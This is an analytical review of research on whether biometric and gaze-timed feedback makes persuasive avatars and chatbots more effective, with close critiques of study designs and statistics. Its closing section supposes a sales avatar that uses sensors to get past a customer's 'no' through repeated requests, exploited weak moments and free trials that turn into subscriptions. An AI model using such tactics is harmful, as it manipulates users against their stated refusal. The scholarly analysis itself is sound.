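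Commercial funding does not always bias research in the same direction. The Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, and six corporate sponsors paid for the work by Venkatraman and colleagues, and the sponsors supplied the adverts. The sponsors bought advertising research, so they had good reason to want to know which methods were a waste of money, and most of the methods performed badly. One drawback of the arrangement was that a financial company gave the researchers its own elasticity estimates without saying exactly how it had calculated them, so they repeated the analysis without that company's data as a check.

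Such ties are common in the field. Temple University (2022) said that later research by Venkatraman would have been impossible without its partnership with Ipsos, a market-research company. *Consumer Behaviour through the Eyes of Neurophysiological Measures* (Cherubino, Martinez-Levy and colleagues, 2019) reviews how useful such methods are and lists BrainSigns, a neuromarketing company, among its affiliations. Temple's announcement also suggested that some adverts may help viewers recognise a brand later without making them buy during the broadcast.

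The larger worry is unpublished research. If a company ran 20 independent trials of a measure with no predictive value, it would have a 64% chance of at least one result with a *p*-value below 0.05. It could advertise that trial and withhold the other 19. Customers would have no way of knowing, and competitors with better measures would find it hard to prove that theirs were better.

Small samples can mislead academics too. *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements* used brain and gaze recordings from 26 people to explain the performance of ten banner adverts, and found that five measures together did better than any one alone. But with only ten adverts, five columns of random numbers would, on average, account for more than half of the variation between them. The paper also measured performance by how long internet users spent on the retailer's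 page after clicking, rather than by purchases.

### Prediction without control

In all these experiments, the researchers showed finished adverts and did not change them in response to viewers' bodily reactions, so the results cannot show what effect such changes would have. Tecău and colleagues nevertheless recommend that organisations continuously adapt their campaigns using biometric and behavioural feedback from the audience, although they had not tested whether this works. They also call for informed consent and warn against manipulation.

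A bodily measure can predict purchases very well even if raising it doesn't cause them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an avatar selling dog food shows each shopper a picture of a puppy. Dog owners' hearts speed up, and 20% of them buy, while other shoppers' hearts stay steady and 1% of them buy. Pulse predicts purchases very well here because it reveals who owns a dog. If the avatar then adds a sudden loud bark, everyone's pulse rises, but no one has a new reason to buy dog food. A system that used pulse to measure its progress would wrongly record the bark as a success.

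A measure that predicts purchases poorly could still be useful for control, so the poor results for pulse and sweat in the advert studies do not rule out that use. Skin conductance rises with both delight and annoyance, so the two could cancel out in a sales forecast. In a conversation, the avatar could still use a rise just after the price is mentioned to decide which subject to return to.

Surveys may also have less of an advantage over bodily measures in a real sale. The people Venkatraman and colleagues paid for opinions about adverts had little reason to hide them, but a customer haggling over a car has a strong reason to hide how much she wants it. Sensors would be most valuable to a seller when customers hide their interest.

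Testing control requires an experiment that varies the feedback. A researcher could give all shoppers the same headset, avatar and set of messages, and randomly assign them to groups. For one group, the system would choose each message using the shopper's own readings. For another, it would use readings recorded from an earlier shopper, so the messages would still vary but would not respond to the person hearing them. Any difference in purchases between these two groups would then come from the feedback. In a third group, the avatar would ask shoppers what was holding them back, to test whether the seller needed the sensors.

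## Does timing a question to someone's gaze change the answer?

A series of gaze experiments comes close to the test of control that the advert studies lacked. A computer shows everyone the same choices and varies only when it asks for a decision. It waits until the person has looked at one particular answer for a set time, then asks. Researchers call this a gaze-contingent prompt.

### Moral questions with a hidden target

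Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tried the method on moral questions. Participants heard a statement over headphones, such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable". Two answers, such as "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable", then appeared side by side on a screen. An eye tracker checked every 10 milliseconds where the participant was looking. The researchers told participants that the answers would stay up for a short, random time, after which they should quickly pick the one they thought morally right.

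In the first experiment, with 20 people, the answers vanished as soon as the participant had looked at one for a total of 750 milliseconds and at the other for 250. Participants chose the answer they had looked at longer in 59.6% of trials. People therefore show the same gaze bias when answering moral questions as when choosing between faces.

In the second experiment, the computer secretly picked one of the two answers at random as the target before each trial. The answers now vanished once the participant had looked at the target for 750 milliseconds and the other answer for 250. Because the target was random, participants would choose it half the time if the timing made no difference. The 20 new participants chose it in 58.2% of trials. A third experiment, with 21 people, let participants answer before the prompt, which they did in about a fifth of trials. In the rest, they chose the target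 55.4% of the time.

The researchers asked participants afterwards whether the timing had seemed odd and what they thought the eye tracker was for, and no one connected the timing to the eye tracker. Boredom doesn't seem to explain the result. Participants in the third experiment rated the importance of the questions at 4.91 out of 7 on average, and their ratings were about the same whether or not they had chosen the target. Pärnamets and colleagues suggested that portable eyewear could monitor shoppers and time interventions on them in the same way.

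Taken at face value, 58.2% is a large effect. It means people gave a particular answer about 58% of the time when the computer was aiming for it and about 42% of the time when the computer was aiming for the other.

### How dropped trials can create an effect

The prompt did not always fire, because some participants looked at only one answer and the eye tracker sometimes lost track of their eyes. In those trials, the computer asked for a decision after three seconds anyway. The researchers excluded these time-outs from their main analysis, which removed 15.8% of trials in the second experiment and 9.9% in the third. In 2018, Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley argued in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* that excluding them could produce the result by itself.

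Suppose a participant has a firm preference on each of 100 questions that no timing would change. The computer makes the preferred answer the target in 50 trials and the other answer the target in the other 50. When the preferred answer is the target, the prompt is easily triggered, because the participant is happy to look at that answer and needs only to glance at the other. When the other answer is the target, the participant would have to look for 750 milliseconds at an answer they have already dismissed, so more trials run out of time. These invented figures show how the trials might divide.

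| | Prompt fires | Time-out | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the target | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other answer is the target | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Choices that match the target | 45 of 75 (60%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The participant always picks the preferred answer. Over all 100 trials, their choices match the target exactly half the time, as they should, because the timing had no effect. Excluding the trials that timed out raises the match rate to 60%, slightly higher than the published result. The computer chose its targets fairly, but the excluded trials are mostly those in which the participant was going to choose the non-target answer. A drug trial has the same problem if it drops everyone who stopped taking the pills, since patients who felt worse were probably the most likely to stop.

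Newell and Le Pelley also ran a modified version of the experiment, which Falandays and Spivey (2020) summarise in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*. Participants tended to choose the non-target answer on trials that timed out, and the effect on moral answers disappeared once those trials were put back into the analysis. The timing still shifted some perceptual judgements. Newell and Le Pelley concluded that such a subtle manipulation cannot influence moral reasoning.

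The original paper had reported the figures with every trial included, and they were 53.8% for the second experiment and 53.3% for the third, both still above chance on the usual tests. The objection therefore accounts for only part of the original effect, more than half in one experiment and more than a third in the other.

### Questions that split people evenly

Falandays and Spivey suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had firmer opinions. The statements came from the original study in London, and nobody had checked whether the statements divided opinion in the new population. So Falandays and Spivey rewrote them, tested them in an online survey, and kept 36 for which each answer drew 40% to 60% of respondents. They added 36 yes-or-no questions, such as whether bacteria can live in boiling water, but didn't check whether these divided opinion. Then they ran the prompt experiment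 on 56 students.

| Experiment | People | Target chosen, time-outs dropped | Target chosen, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pärnamets and colleagues, experiment 2 | 20 | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| Pärnamets and colleagues, experiment 3 | 21 | 55.4% | 53.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, moral statements | 56 | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, yes-or-no questions | 56 | 65.7% | 49% |

The last row shows the artefact in real data. The yes-or-no questions gave the largest effect in the table when the researchers excluded time-outs, and no effect when they included them.

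For the moral statements, whether 52.3% differs significantly from 50% depends on the test. A simple test gives a *p*-value of 0.007. A stricter one, which allows for differences between questions as well as between people, gives about 0.087, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Falandays and Spivey attribute the weaker result to a shortage of data. They may be right, but that would also make 52.3% a rough estimate.

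They also take the difference between the two kinds of question as a sign that the prompt works only on people who are undecided. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the prompt failed to fire in 65% of the yes/no trials, which may be why it had no effect in them. Anyone who has read "yes" knows that the other answer is "no" and has little reason to look at it.

Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018), in *The Power of Attention*, had the same difficulty in a study of 116 people. Participants chose the target more often than chance, but Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, point out that 38% of trials ended with an early answer and another 19% timed out, leaving fewer than half for the analysis. In a second study, Ghaffari and Fiedler stopped prompting participants to answer and instead controlled what was visible on the screen, so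 they had no trials to exclude. Guiding people's attention in this way changed 1.19% of choices.

### A model of a wavering choice

The leading explanation for why timing would matter is the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published in 2010. *Modelling moral choice as a diffusion process dependent on visual fixations* (Pärnamets, Balkenius and Richardson, 2014) applied it to moral questions. In the model, a decision is a running tally, *x*, that starts at zero. Evidence for the option on the left pushes the tally up, and evidence for the option on the right pushes it down. Without a prompt, the person decides when the tally reaches an upper or lower limit. A prompt stops the process early, and the person picks the option the tally favors at that moment.

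Gaze affects the tally because the option a person is looking at counts in full, while the other counts for less. At each time step *t*, the tally changes as follows.

looking left: *x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *d*(*L* − θ*R*) + *W*

looking right: *x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *d*(θ*L* − *R*) + *W*

*L* and *R* are the values this person places on the two options, *d* sets how fast the tally moves, and *W* is random noise. The discount θ ranges from 0, where an option's value has no effect on the tally while the person looks away from it, to 1, where gaze makes no difference.

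Falandays and colleagues used a time step of one millisecond, with *d* = 0.001 and θ = 0.5. If two answers appeal equally, with *L* and *R* both at 0.5, each millisecond spent looking at the left answer raises the tally by 0.001 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.00025, and each millisecond on the right answer lowers it by the same amount. Without noise, 750 milliseconds on the left and 250 on the right bring the tally to 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125, which favors the left answer. Another 500 milliseconds on the right before the prompt would return it to zero. Noise spreads the tally with a standard deviation of about 0.32 over one second, so if the prompt came after the first second, the left answer would be ahead in about 65% of cases.

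If the left answer is instead much more attractive, with *L* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.2, the tally rises by 0.0007 per millisecond while the person looks left and still rises by 0.001 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.0002 while they look right. Looking at the worse answer slows the tally but doesn't reverse it. With this discount, gaze can reverse the direction only if the worse answer is worth more than half as much as the better one. The model therefore predicts that a well-timed prompt will have the most effect on people who are nearly indifferent.

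Falandays and colleagues simulated 50,000 trials of each kind, using the three-second limit and a rule that made the simulated gaze wander. The simulation chose the target in 56.1% of all trials with evenly matched answers and 52.0% with the lopsided pair. When they excluded trials that timed out, the figures rose to 79.7% and 89.0%, so the lopsided pair had the higher figure even though timing had less effect on it.

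The simulation shows that the model can produce this pattern, but I wouldn't treat its percentages as forecasts, because the researchers did not fit the model to human data and its effects are larger than those found in people. In the earlier version that Falandays and Spivey published, lopsided pairs still gave 55.5% with all trials included, close to the 57.8% for even pairs. How quickly the effect fades as preferences get firmer seems to depend on the details of the model.

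### Sure points against a gamble

Le Pelley and Newell, the two critics of the original study, later found an effect themselves in choices about money rather than morals (*Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, 2026). They tested 217 students in two experiments and analysed data from 208, excluding nine who had often chosen plainly worse options. On each trial, a student chose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. The points counted towards a cash bonus.

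The researchers looked for each student's indifference point, where the sure option and the gamble seem equally good. Suppose the first choice is between a sure 60 points and a 50% chance of 120. If the student takes the sure points, the next choice is between a sure 50 and a 50% chance of 130. If the student takes the gamble, the values move the other way. Over 36 trials, the steps shrank from ten points to one, and the offers settled near the indifference point. Each student went through this twice, once with the sure option as the target of the prompt and once with the gamble. The prompt followed the old rule of 750 and 250 milliseconds.

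The two runs ended in different places on average, which should not happen if timing had no effect. When students were prompted to choose while looking at the gamble, a sure 100 points matched a 50% chance of 266 points. When they were prompted while looking at the sure option, the gamble's prize had to be about 6% larger, at 283 points, to match it.

Le Pelley and Newell kept all of these trials, including the roughly 12% in which the prompt did not fire, so the exclusion artefact cannot explain the result. The effect sizes were 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.26 in the second, so the average shift was small compared with how much the shifts varied between students. The researchers used one-sided tests and did not preregister the first experiment, but the effect was similar in the second, which had more than twice as many people. In that experiment, 46 of the 147 students finished both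 runs at exactly the same point. Le Pelley and Newell think these students may have remembered where they finished the first run and aimed for the same point again.

The prompt might also have simply cut students off before they had read the other option. To guard against this, the researchers used a very plain display (a fully coloured ring for a sure thing, a half-coloured ring for a gamble) and mixed in check trials in which one option was far better. Students chose the better option at least 95% of the time, so they could read both. But in these trials the prompt came once a student had looked at each option for 750 milliseconds, so it favoured neither. The check trials therefore cannot show that firm preferences resist the prompt. To test that, the researchers would have had to time the prompt to the worse option and see whether any students chose it.

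### The last look

When the prompt fired in the first gamble experiment, students had looked at the target for an average of 765 milliseconds and at the other option for 775. The times were close because the rule sets a minimum of 250 milliseconds for the other option but no maximum, and people often look at it for much longer than that before their time on the target reaches 750. Neither the mere exposure effect, an older idea that people come to like things by looking at them, nor Shimojo's proposal, which builds on it and holds that looking and liking reinforce each other, therefore explains the prompt's effect. Both would require students to have looked at the target for longer than the other option.

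The prompt did control the last look, which fell on the target in about 88% of trials. Similarly, in the moral experiments, Pärnamets and colleagues found that the answer a participant looked at last predicted their choice more strongly than the difference in total looking time did.

The drift-diffusion model explains this better, but only with an added assumption. If a person has looked at both options for the same amount of time, the two pulls in the equation cancel and the tally returns to near zero. Le Pelley and Newell suggest that people keep collecting evidence for the option they saw last, even after it has left the screen. With the settings used above, an extra 300 milliseconds of this would add 0.075 to the target's side, enough for people to choose the target about 57% of the time. The researchers stopped recording gaze when the options disappeared, so they could not check this.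 Pärnamets and colleagues had proposed another fix, a tally that leaks, so that recent evidence counts more than old evidence.

None of these experiments rules out the simpler possibility that people's eyes merely follow whichever option is ahead at the moment. The experiments randomise when the question comes, not where people look, so a prompt timed to gaze would then catch people at a favourable moment even if looking added nothing to liking. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (2026) raises a related challenge to the model, that people may look at an option because they have already chosen it. That cannot fully explain the results here, since no timing could alter a decision someone had already made. Pleskac (2023) adds that people are not always attending to what their eyes rest on. Experiments that force people to look at one option for longer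 should help settle the matter, but Bhatnagar and Orquin (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, describe the evidence as mixed and contested.

If timing a question to someone's gaze changes the answer, a seller could use the technique without knowing whether gaze influenced the choice or only revealed it.

### What good timing is worth

With all trials counted, the prompt moved choices on moral questions from 50% to between 52% and 54%, and Newell and Le Pelley's own attempt found no effect. Suppose the avatar in the virtual shop has 10,000 customers who are evenly torn over the subscription, and it asks each of them to decide just as their eyes settle on the offer. If the laboratory figures carried over, about 5,200 to 5,400 would accept instead of 5,000. A company would welcome the extra sales, but the effect on any one customer is slight, and most customers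 are not evenly torn.

The effect would probably be weaker still in a real shop. The students had to choose one of two options within moments of the prompt, whereas a customer can walk away or ask for time to think. People who are allowed to answer early often do, and then the computer can't time the prompt. Gaze and choice can still be linked when people answer early, though. Wang and Liu (2021), in *Can longer gaze duration determine risky investment decisions?*, let participants answer as soon as they had decided, and found that both the value of the options and the time spent looking at them influenced the decision.

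All of these experiments asked people for an answer while they were still weighing the options, and none asked again after a refusal. In the drift-diffusion model, the process ends once a person decides, so the model does not predict how a customer who has just declined the subscription would respond if the avatar waited for another long look at the offer and asked again.

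## Do persuaders that read the body change more minds?

In the gaze experiments, the computer chose when to ask for an answer, but everyone saw the same words. Wei and colleagues built a chatbot that wrote new arguments as it went along, and tested whether it changed more minds when it also received the listener's heart rate and pupil size.

### Four arguments in a headset

The 24 participants, recruited through a university, first rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media. Each participant picked four statements on which they held a clear view, and the chatbot argued against their view on each for six to eight minutes, using at most two sentences per turn. Participants had 50 seconds to answer aloud, while a red light flashed. The researchers showed no avatar so that a face would not influence how participants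 judged the arguments. After each conversation, participants rated the statement again and scored the chatbot's persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

The chatbot received bodily data in two of the four conversations. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they couldn't see which conversations used sensing. They had the first two, one with sensing and one without, before they knew the chatbot could use their signals. The experimenter then told them it would read their heart rate and pupils, and they had two more, again one with sensing and one without.

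| | With sensing | Without sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Average persuasiveness rating before disclosure | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations in which opinion moved towards the chatbot | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Opinion did not move | 16 | 28 |
| Opinion moved away | 6 | 6 |

Ratings before disclosure differed by 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). The other rows cover the whole session but exclude three conversations that began at the neutral midpoint and so had no opposite side. On average, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot with sensing than without (interval 0.06 to 1.07), so the data fit anything from almost no effect to a very large one.

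Some of the movement in both columns was not caused by argument. Participants chose statements on which they had clear views, and someone who starts at 7 can only stay there or move down. If people rate a statement slightly differently each time they see it, many of those small changes will look like movement towards the chatbot's position. This affects conversations with and without sensing alike, so it can't easily explain the gap between them, but it means that the 12 conversations without sensing in which people shifted can't all be counted as proven cases of persuasion.

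Favourable ratings of the chatbot also did not always come with changes of opinion. One participant found its points "quite valid" but kept a very strong opinion. Wei and colleagues mention two recent studies of chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Emotional language or a different personality changed people's trust and empathy in those studies, but did not consistently change their donations. A seller would care much more about changed opinions than about ratings. In this experiment, the evidence is weaker for the average shift in opinion (*p* = 0.029) than for the difference in ratings (*p* = 0.003), although the comparison of how often opinion moved towards the chatbot at all also gives *p* = 0.003.

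### After participants knew

Once participants knew about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could easily be chance. This doesn't show that disclosure protects people, because disclosure always came halfway through the session, and tiredness, boredom or a third round of contradiction could have had the same effect.

Wei and colleagues looked for signs of a gradual decline and found none. The average ratings of the four conversations, in order and adjusted for sensing, were 2.84, 3.24, 1.96 and 2.12. Ratings dropped abruptly just after the announcement, which fits disclosure better than gradual fatigue. But the announcement also interrupted participants and reminded them that this was an experiment. The researchers say that separating these explanations would require telling some participants and not others.

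Although the ratings fell after disclosure, opinions moved towards the chatbot's by about as much on average as before. People may think less of a persuader once they know its methods but still be persuaded as much, although a study of 24 people could miss a moderate change. Knowing about the sensing did not help participants spot it either, and one said they "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with the signals.

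### The instruction that came with the data

A bigger problem than disclosure is that only the conversations with sensing included the instruction to infer the participant's state and adapt. The 0.57 points therefore reflect the combined effect of the data and the instruction, and the headset data may have contributed nothing.

An instruction of this kind could plausibly change a chatbot's style regardless of the data. In the logs, 92% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark without sensing, compared with 68% with sensing. The length of the replies hardly differed. If a two-sentence reply includes a question such as "If AI-generated art can also move people, why should it not be valued equally?", only one sentence is left for a claim. The version with sensing asserted things outright more often, and its conversations were slightly shorter, by 0.77 turns on average. Hackenburg's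 team found that prompts which produced more factual claims also tended to persuade more. If plain assertion explains the result, a developer could get the same benefit without a headset by telling an ordinary chatbot to ask fewer questions.

That is a guess. Wei and colleagues point out that rhetorical questions can change how people process an argument, but they did not test whether the change in style caused the change in opinion. They also did not count factual claims.

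Their preliminary test with four judges offers some evidence on the other side. The judges saw far more adaptation when the chatbot had data as well as the instruction, so the data did affect the text. But a model given the instruction and a set of numbers will probably use the numbers whether or not they are informative. For example, it may offer reassurance when told that a person's heart rate has been unsteady. The judges would mark the reassuring tone as adaptation even if the heart rate data came from someone else.

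### Someone else's heartbeat

The experiment needed a condition in which the chatbot had the same instruction but received real bodily data from someone other than the participant. Researchers call this a yoked control, because it ties each participant to a partner whose recording replaces their own. The shop experiment proposed earlier does the same with readings from a previous shopper. The table lists the conditions that a full experiment on the chatbot would compare.

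| Version of the chatbot | Instruction to adapt | Bodily data | Did Wei and colleagues measure its effect on opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | None | Yes |
| Instructed | Yes | None | No |
| Swapped | Yes | Another participant's | No |
| Matched | Yes | The listener's own | Yes |

The gap between the plain and the matched chatbot is the sum of three smaller gaps.

matched − plain = (instructed − plain) + (swapped − instructed) + (matched − swapped)

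The first bracket is the effect of telling the model to adapt. The second is the effect of giving it numbers to react to, which could make its tone more varied. Only the last bracket depends on reading this particular person, so the claim that biometric feedback makes the model more persuasive holds only if that bracket is above zero.

Resting heart rates differ between people, so the researcher has to swap the baseline along with the readings. Heart rates and pupils may also settle down as a session goes on, so the third turn of one conversation should receive data from the third turn of another. Matching the turns gives the chatbot with swapped data fairly accurate information about how an average person reacts at that stage. The comparison requires this because a seller could learn the average once, in a laboratory, and then sell to everybody else without sensors.

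Wrong data might also make a chatbot less persuasive than one that ignores the body, for example by leading it to soothe a bored listener or press a frightened one. The matched version would then beat the swapped version even if matching worked no better than ordinary good manners. The experiment therefore also needs the instructed chatbot. If the sensor is useful, the matched version would beat both the swapped version and the instructed chatbot.

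### Avatars that copy head movements

In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) had a computer-generated speaker present an argument to students in virtual reality. For half of the students, the speaker copied the student's own head movements after a four-second delay. For the rest, it replayed another participant's movements. The speaker gave the same talk and moved like a human in both groups, so the only difference was whose movements it used.

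*Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005) describes a study in which 69 students listened to a computer-controlled speaker talk for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. Students whose head movements it copied rated it as more persuasive and more likeable. The feedback loop is very simple. The software copies every movement, with a delay to keep people from noticing, and needs no theory of emotion and does not choose between messages. Head movements are not fully involuntary, since anyone can hold their head still, but people don't usually plan them.

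Eight students noticed the copying, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. All eight were in the copied group, since no one else was copied, and they made up roughly a quarter of it. If they felt mocked and rated the speaker badly, excluding them would have made the mimic look better than it was, much as dropping timed-out trials did for the gaze prompt. If a company used mimicry on customers, its results would include the people who noticed.

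The effect may also arise because people are put off by a speaker whose movements are unrelated to their own. *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005) reports that students whose movements the speaker copied kept it in view on average, while some of the others turned their heads until it was out of sight. It is hard to be persuaded by a speaker you aren't looking at. Copying may have held people's attention, or the unrelated movements may have lost it.

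Later tests of mimicry have been less favorable. *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) reports two studies. In the first, participants took turns with an avatar to describe photographs. One avatar copied the participant's head and upper-body movements after one or three seconds, and another replayed recorded movements. The 50 people in the analysis felt slightly more rapport with the copying avatar (0.69 against 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1). They did not trust it more, feel more similar to it or find the conversation smoother. Hale and Hamilton ran eight such comparisons, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about a third of the time.

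They then preregistered a second study, publicly fixing the design and analysis before collecting data. They chose a sample of 40, large enough to detect an effect the size of the first one 99% of the time. The difference in rapport was 0.01 or 0.02 and not significant. The study also included a maze in which participants could follow an avatar's advice, a better proxy for influence than a rating. When the avatar appeared to come from their own part of the world, participants followed the copying avatar's advice 64% of the time and the other avatar's 61% of the time. When it appeared to come from elsewhere, the figures were 62% and 64%. Hale and Hamilton concluded that their first result may have been a false positive.

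The avatar didn't argue for anything in either study, so the results don't directly contradict the campus security experiment. Hale and Hamilton suggest several possible reasons for the failure, including that their avatars may have lacked expressions that accompany copying in real life. But they report that other teams using virtual mimicry had mixed results too, including one in which copying increased liking and trust for one avatar but not another. Hale and Hamilton also found that people noticed the copying more often when the delay was shorter (11 of 36 people at one second, compared with one of 26 at three seconds).

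### What resistance looks like from the wrist

Unlike a system that only copies head movements, a chatbot that adapts its argument has to interpret the signal, and resistance would be the most useful thing to detect. When a message sounds like an order, people often become annoyed and want to do the opposite, which psychologists call reactance. A chatbot that detected this in time could soften its tone.

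*Psychophysiological Measures of Reactance to Persuasive Messages Advocating Limited Meat Consumption* (2019) tested whether reactance, the urge to resist pressure, shows in the body. The 56 people in the analysis normally ate meat more than five times a week. Each watched a three-minute message in favour of eating less meat. One group heard commands to become vegetarian, and the other heard much the same content phrased as a choice. Electrodes recorded their heartbeat and the skin conductance of their fingertips.

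As intended, people who heard the commanding version reported more anger and a stronger sense that someone was threatening their freedom. Heart rate was 1.3 beats a minute higher during the messages than during a film of sea life, and the heartbeat became more regular, but these changes were about the same in both groups. Heart readings from a watch could have shown that a message was playing, but they would not have helped a persuader decide whether to soften it.

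The researchers then tried to predict each person's reactance. The bodily measures alone did not predict it, but reactance was lower among people who had said a week earlier that they intended to eat less meat. The best model combined these intentions with the heart measures, so sensors may help a persuader who has already asked people about their intentions. The improvement was small, the sample was modest, and the researchers fitted several models to find it. Neither version of the message changed attitudes or intentions on average, which also limits what we can learn from the experiment about successful persuasion.

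*Psychophysiological Reactions to Persuasive Messages Deploying Persuasion Principles* showed 56 people messages about oral care based on different persuasion principles. The researchers found no distinct bodily reaction to each principle, and no distinctive reaction among people susceptible to a given one. Either pattern could have helped a system try several appeals and keep the one that worked. The researchers could distinguish persuasion from rest, and people who described themselves as harder to persuade in general tended to show larger changes in skin conductance and in the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth. This makes it risky to treat a strong reaction as a sign of interest.

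### Prompts for people who asked for them

Health apps use the same kind of loop more openly. A typical one tracks the wearer's heart rate, estimates how aroused they are and, when the estimate is high, sends a short message suggesting that they stop and reflect or do a breathing exercise. Wei and colleagues describe several similar designs, including stress support triggered by a wearable device and a system that uses skin conductance and mouse movements to decide when a language model should help someone fill in a survey.

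Apps that respond to biometric readings can easily seem more effective than they are. If an app sends a prompt whenever a person's pulse is unusually fast, the pulse may be back to normal 20 minutes later, but it would probably have slowed anyway, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. To measure the prompt's effect, a researcher can have the app decide at random, with even odds, whether to send it each time the app detects stress. Health researchers call this a micro-randomised trial, and it lets them run many small experiments on each person.

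Even a positive result would not show whether the sensor was worth having. If 60% of prompted people calm down within 20 minutes and 50% of unprompted people do (invented figures), the prompt helps at stressful moments, but a reminder at ten o'clock every morning might help just as much over the day. Testing the sensor requires comparing prompts timed by the wearer's own readings with the same number of prompts timed by somebody else's, which is the swapped-signal control again. One stress-support study in the list by Wei and colleagues is a duoethnography, in which two researchers compare their own experiences. It can show what living with the prompts is like, but not whether their timing matters.

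Some health loops directly measure the behavior they are meant to change. *A panoramic view of personalization based on individual differences* (Alslaity, Chan and Orji, 2023) gives the example of an exercise app that starts with reminders and switches to competition once the user's step count passes a threshold. The step counter measures the walking that the app is meant to encourage, while a pulse sensor in a virtual shop has a much looser connection to sales. Exercise app users have also chosen their goal, and may go along with a badly timed message because they want the app to work, whereas a customer who has declined a subscription is less forgiving.

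### The competition from plain text

Biometric feedback has to improve on chatbots that already persuade well without it. In the experiments by Hackenburg's team, typed conversation moved political opinions about three percentage points further than a written message did. Wei and colleagues cite research in which short dialogues with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

Many researchers would expect a persuader to do better still if it knew its audience. Alslaity and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of personalised persuasive technology, mostly in education, health and exercise, and describe a consensus that treating all users alike makes such systems less effective. In one of these studies, people who play games to seek things out liked praise, while sociable players did not.

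Research on language models gives a more mixed picture. Wei and colleagues report that messages tailored to a person's personality or values beat generic ones in some studies, and that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. But two large studies led by Hackenburg found that microtargeting (fitting a message to facts about the recipient) added little to a strong generic prompt. These results may be compatible with the research on apps. Praise and competition are fixed features of an app, so a user who dislikes them is stuck with them. In a conversation, a person who dislikes an argument says so, and the chatbot can try another without knowing anything about them beforehand.

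The effect that Wei and colleagues report looks suspiciously large by comparison. It is 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 9.5% of the scale's range. That would give the sensing package about three times the effect of switching from a written message to a conversation. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in their topics, participants and methods. Even so, it seems much more likely that the estimate is too high than that heart rate and pupil size matter three times as much as being able to talk back.

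Small studies predictably produce inflated estimates. The confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07 implies a standard error of about 0.26 points. To be statistically significant at the usual threshold, a result must be about twice that, or 0.51 points. If the true effect were 0.18 points, or three percentage points of the scale, an experiment this precise would get a significant result only about one time in ten. Any significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect by a factor of at least 2.8, and about 3.5 on average.

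By the same arithmetic, to detect an effect of 0.18 points 80% of the time, the researchers would need a standard error of about 0.064, a quarter of what they had. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so they would need 16 times as many people, or nearly 400. If reading the right person's body added only one percentage point, they would need about 3,500. Hackenburg's team recruits on that scale because its participants only need a keyboard. Putting thousands of people into headsets one at a time would be much harder, though a company that had already sold the headsets could test that many users in an afternoon.

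### What words leave out

The sensor's contribution also depends on how much the customer says. In an earlier example, a seller who could not hear the shoppers gained two sales per hundred by using their pulse to choose between a discount and an explanation. Suppose now that 80 of every hundred shoppers tell the avatar what is bothering them ("it's too expensive", "I don't see what I'd use it for"), and that their pulse gives no further guidance on how to respond. The sensor can then help only with the other 20. If it helps with them as much as it did before, the gain falls from two sales per hundred shoppers to 0.4.

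Participants in Wei and colleagues' experiment said a great deal. They had chosen the topics, they held clear views, and a flashing light pushed them to reply to every message, so the chatbot received a new statement of their objection about six times per conversation. If bodily data add anything to persuasion, the effect should be clearest with people who give short or evasive answers or have stopped answering, and the experiment included hardly any of them.

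## How could such a system get past a refusal, and when is that manipulation?

The user in the virtual shop has turned down the monthly subscription with a "no, thank you". A human seller could ask again later, cheer the customer up or suggest something cheaper. A system with sensors could do the same, but it could also act as if the customer didn't mean the refusal, which few shop assistants could do without customers objecting.

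### Four ways around a "no"

The simplest way is to wait and ask again. A system that does this stops at the first "yes" but treats every "no" as temporary. Suppose, with invented figures, that the user has a 5% chance of giving in each time the avatar asks, and that one request doesn't affect the next. If *p* is the chance of success per request, the chance that the user has agreed by the *n*th request is

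1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This comes to 14% after three requests and 40% after ten. If sensors let the avatar pick moments when the user is tired or flustered, and *p* rises to 8%, three requests succeed 22% of the time. Without sensors, the avatar would need five requests to do as well, and a user who hears the same question five times will probably notice. Real people are harder to persuade than the formula implies, because someone with a firm objection may never give in, and each request may annoy them more than the last.

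The avatar can try to create a weak moment instead of waiting for one. It might drop the subject, chat about the user's holiday to calm them, and return to the subscription once their pulse has slowed, or it might make them worry about missing out. The sensors can show roughly whether the user's mood has changed, though a slower pulse could mean that they are content or just bored.

The avatar can also ask for something smaller. The user refused a subscription, so offering a free week doesn't contradict their answer. If their eyes had rested on the price, the system might guess that the plan was too expensive and suggest a cheaper one, which some customers would welcome. The smaller request gets around the refusal when it leads back to what the user turned down, as when the free week becomes a paid subscription unless they remember to cancel.

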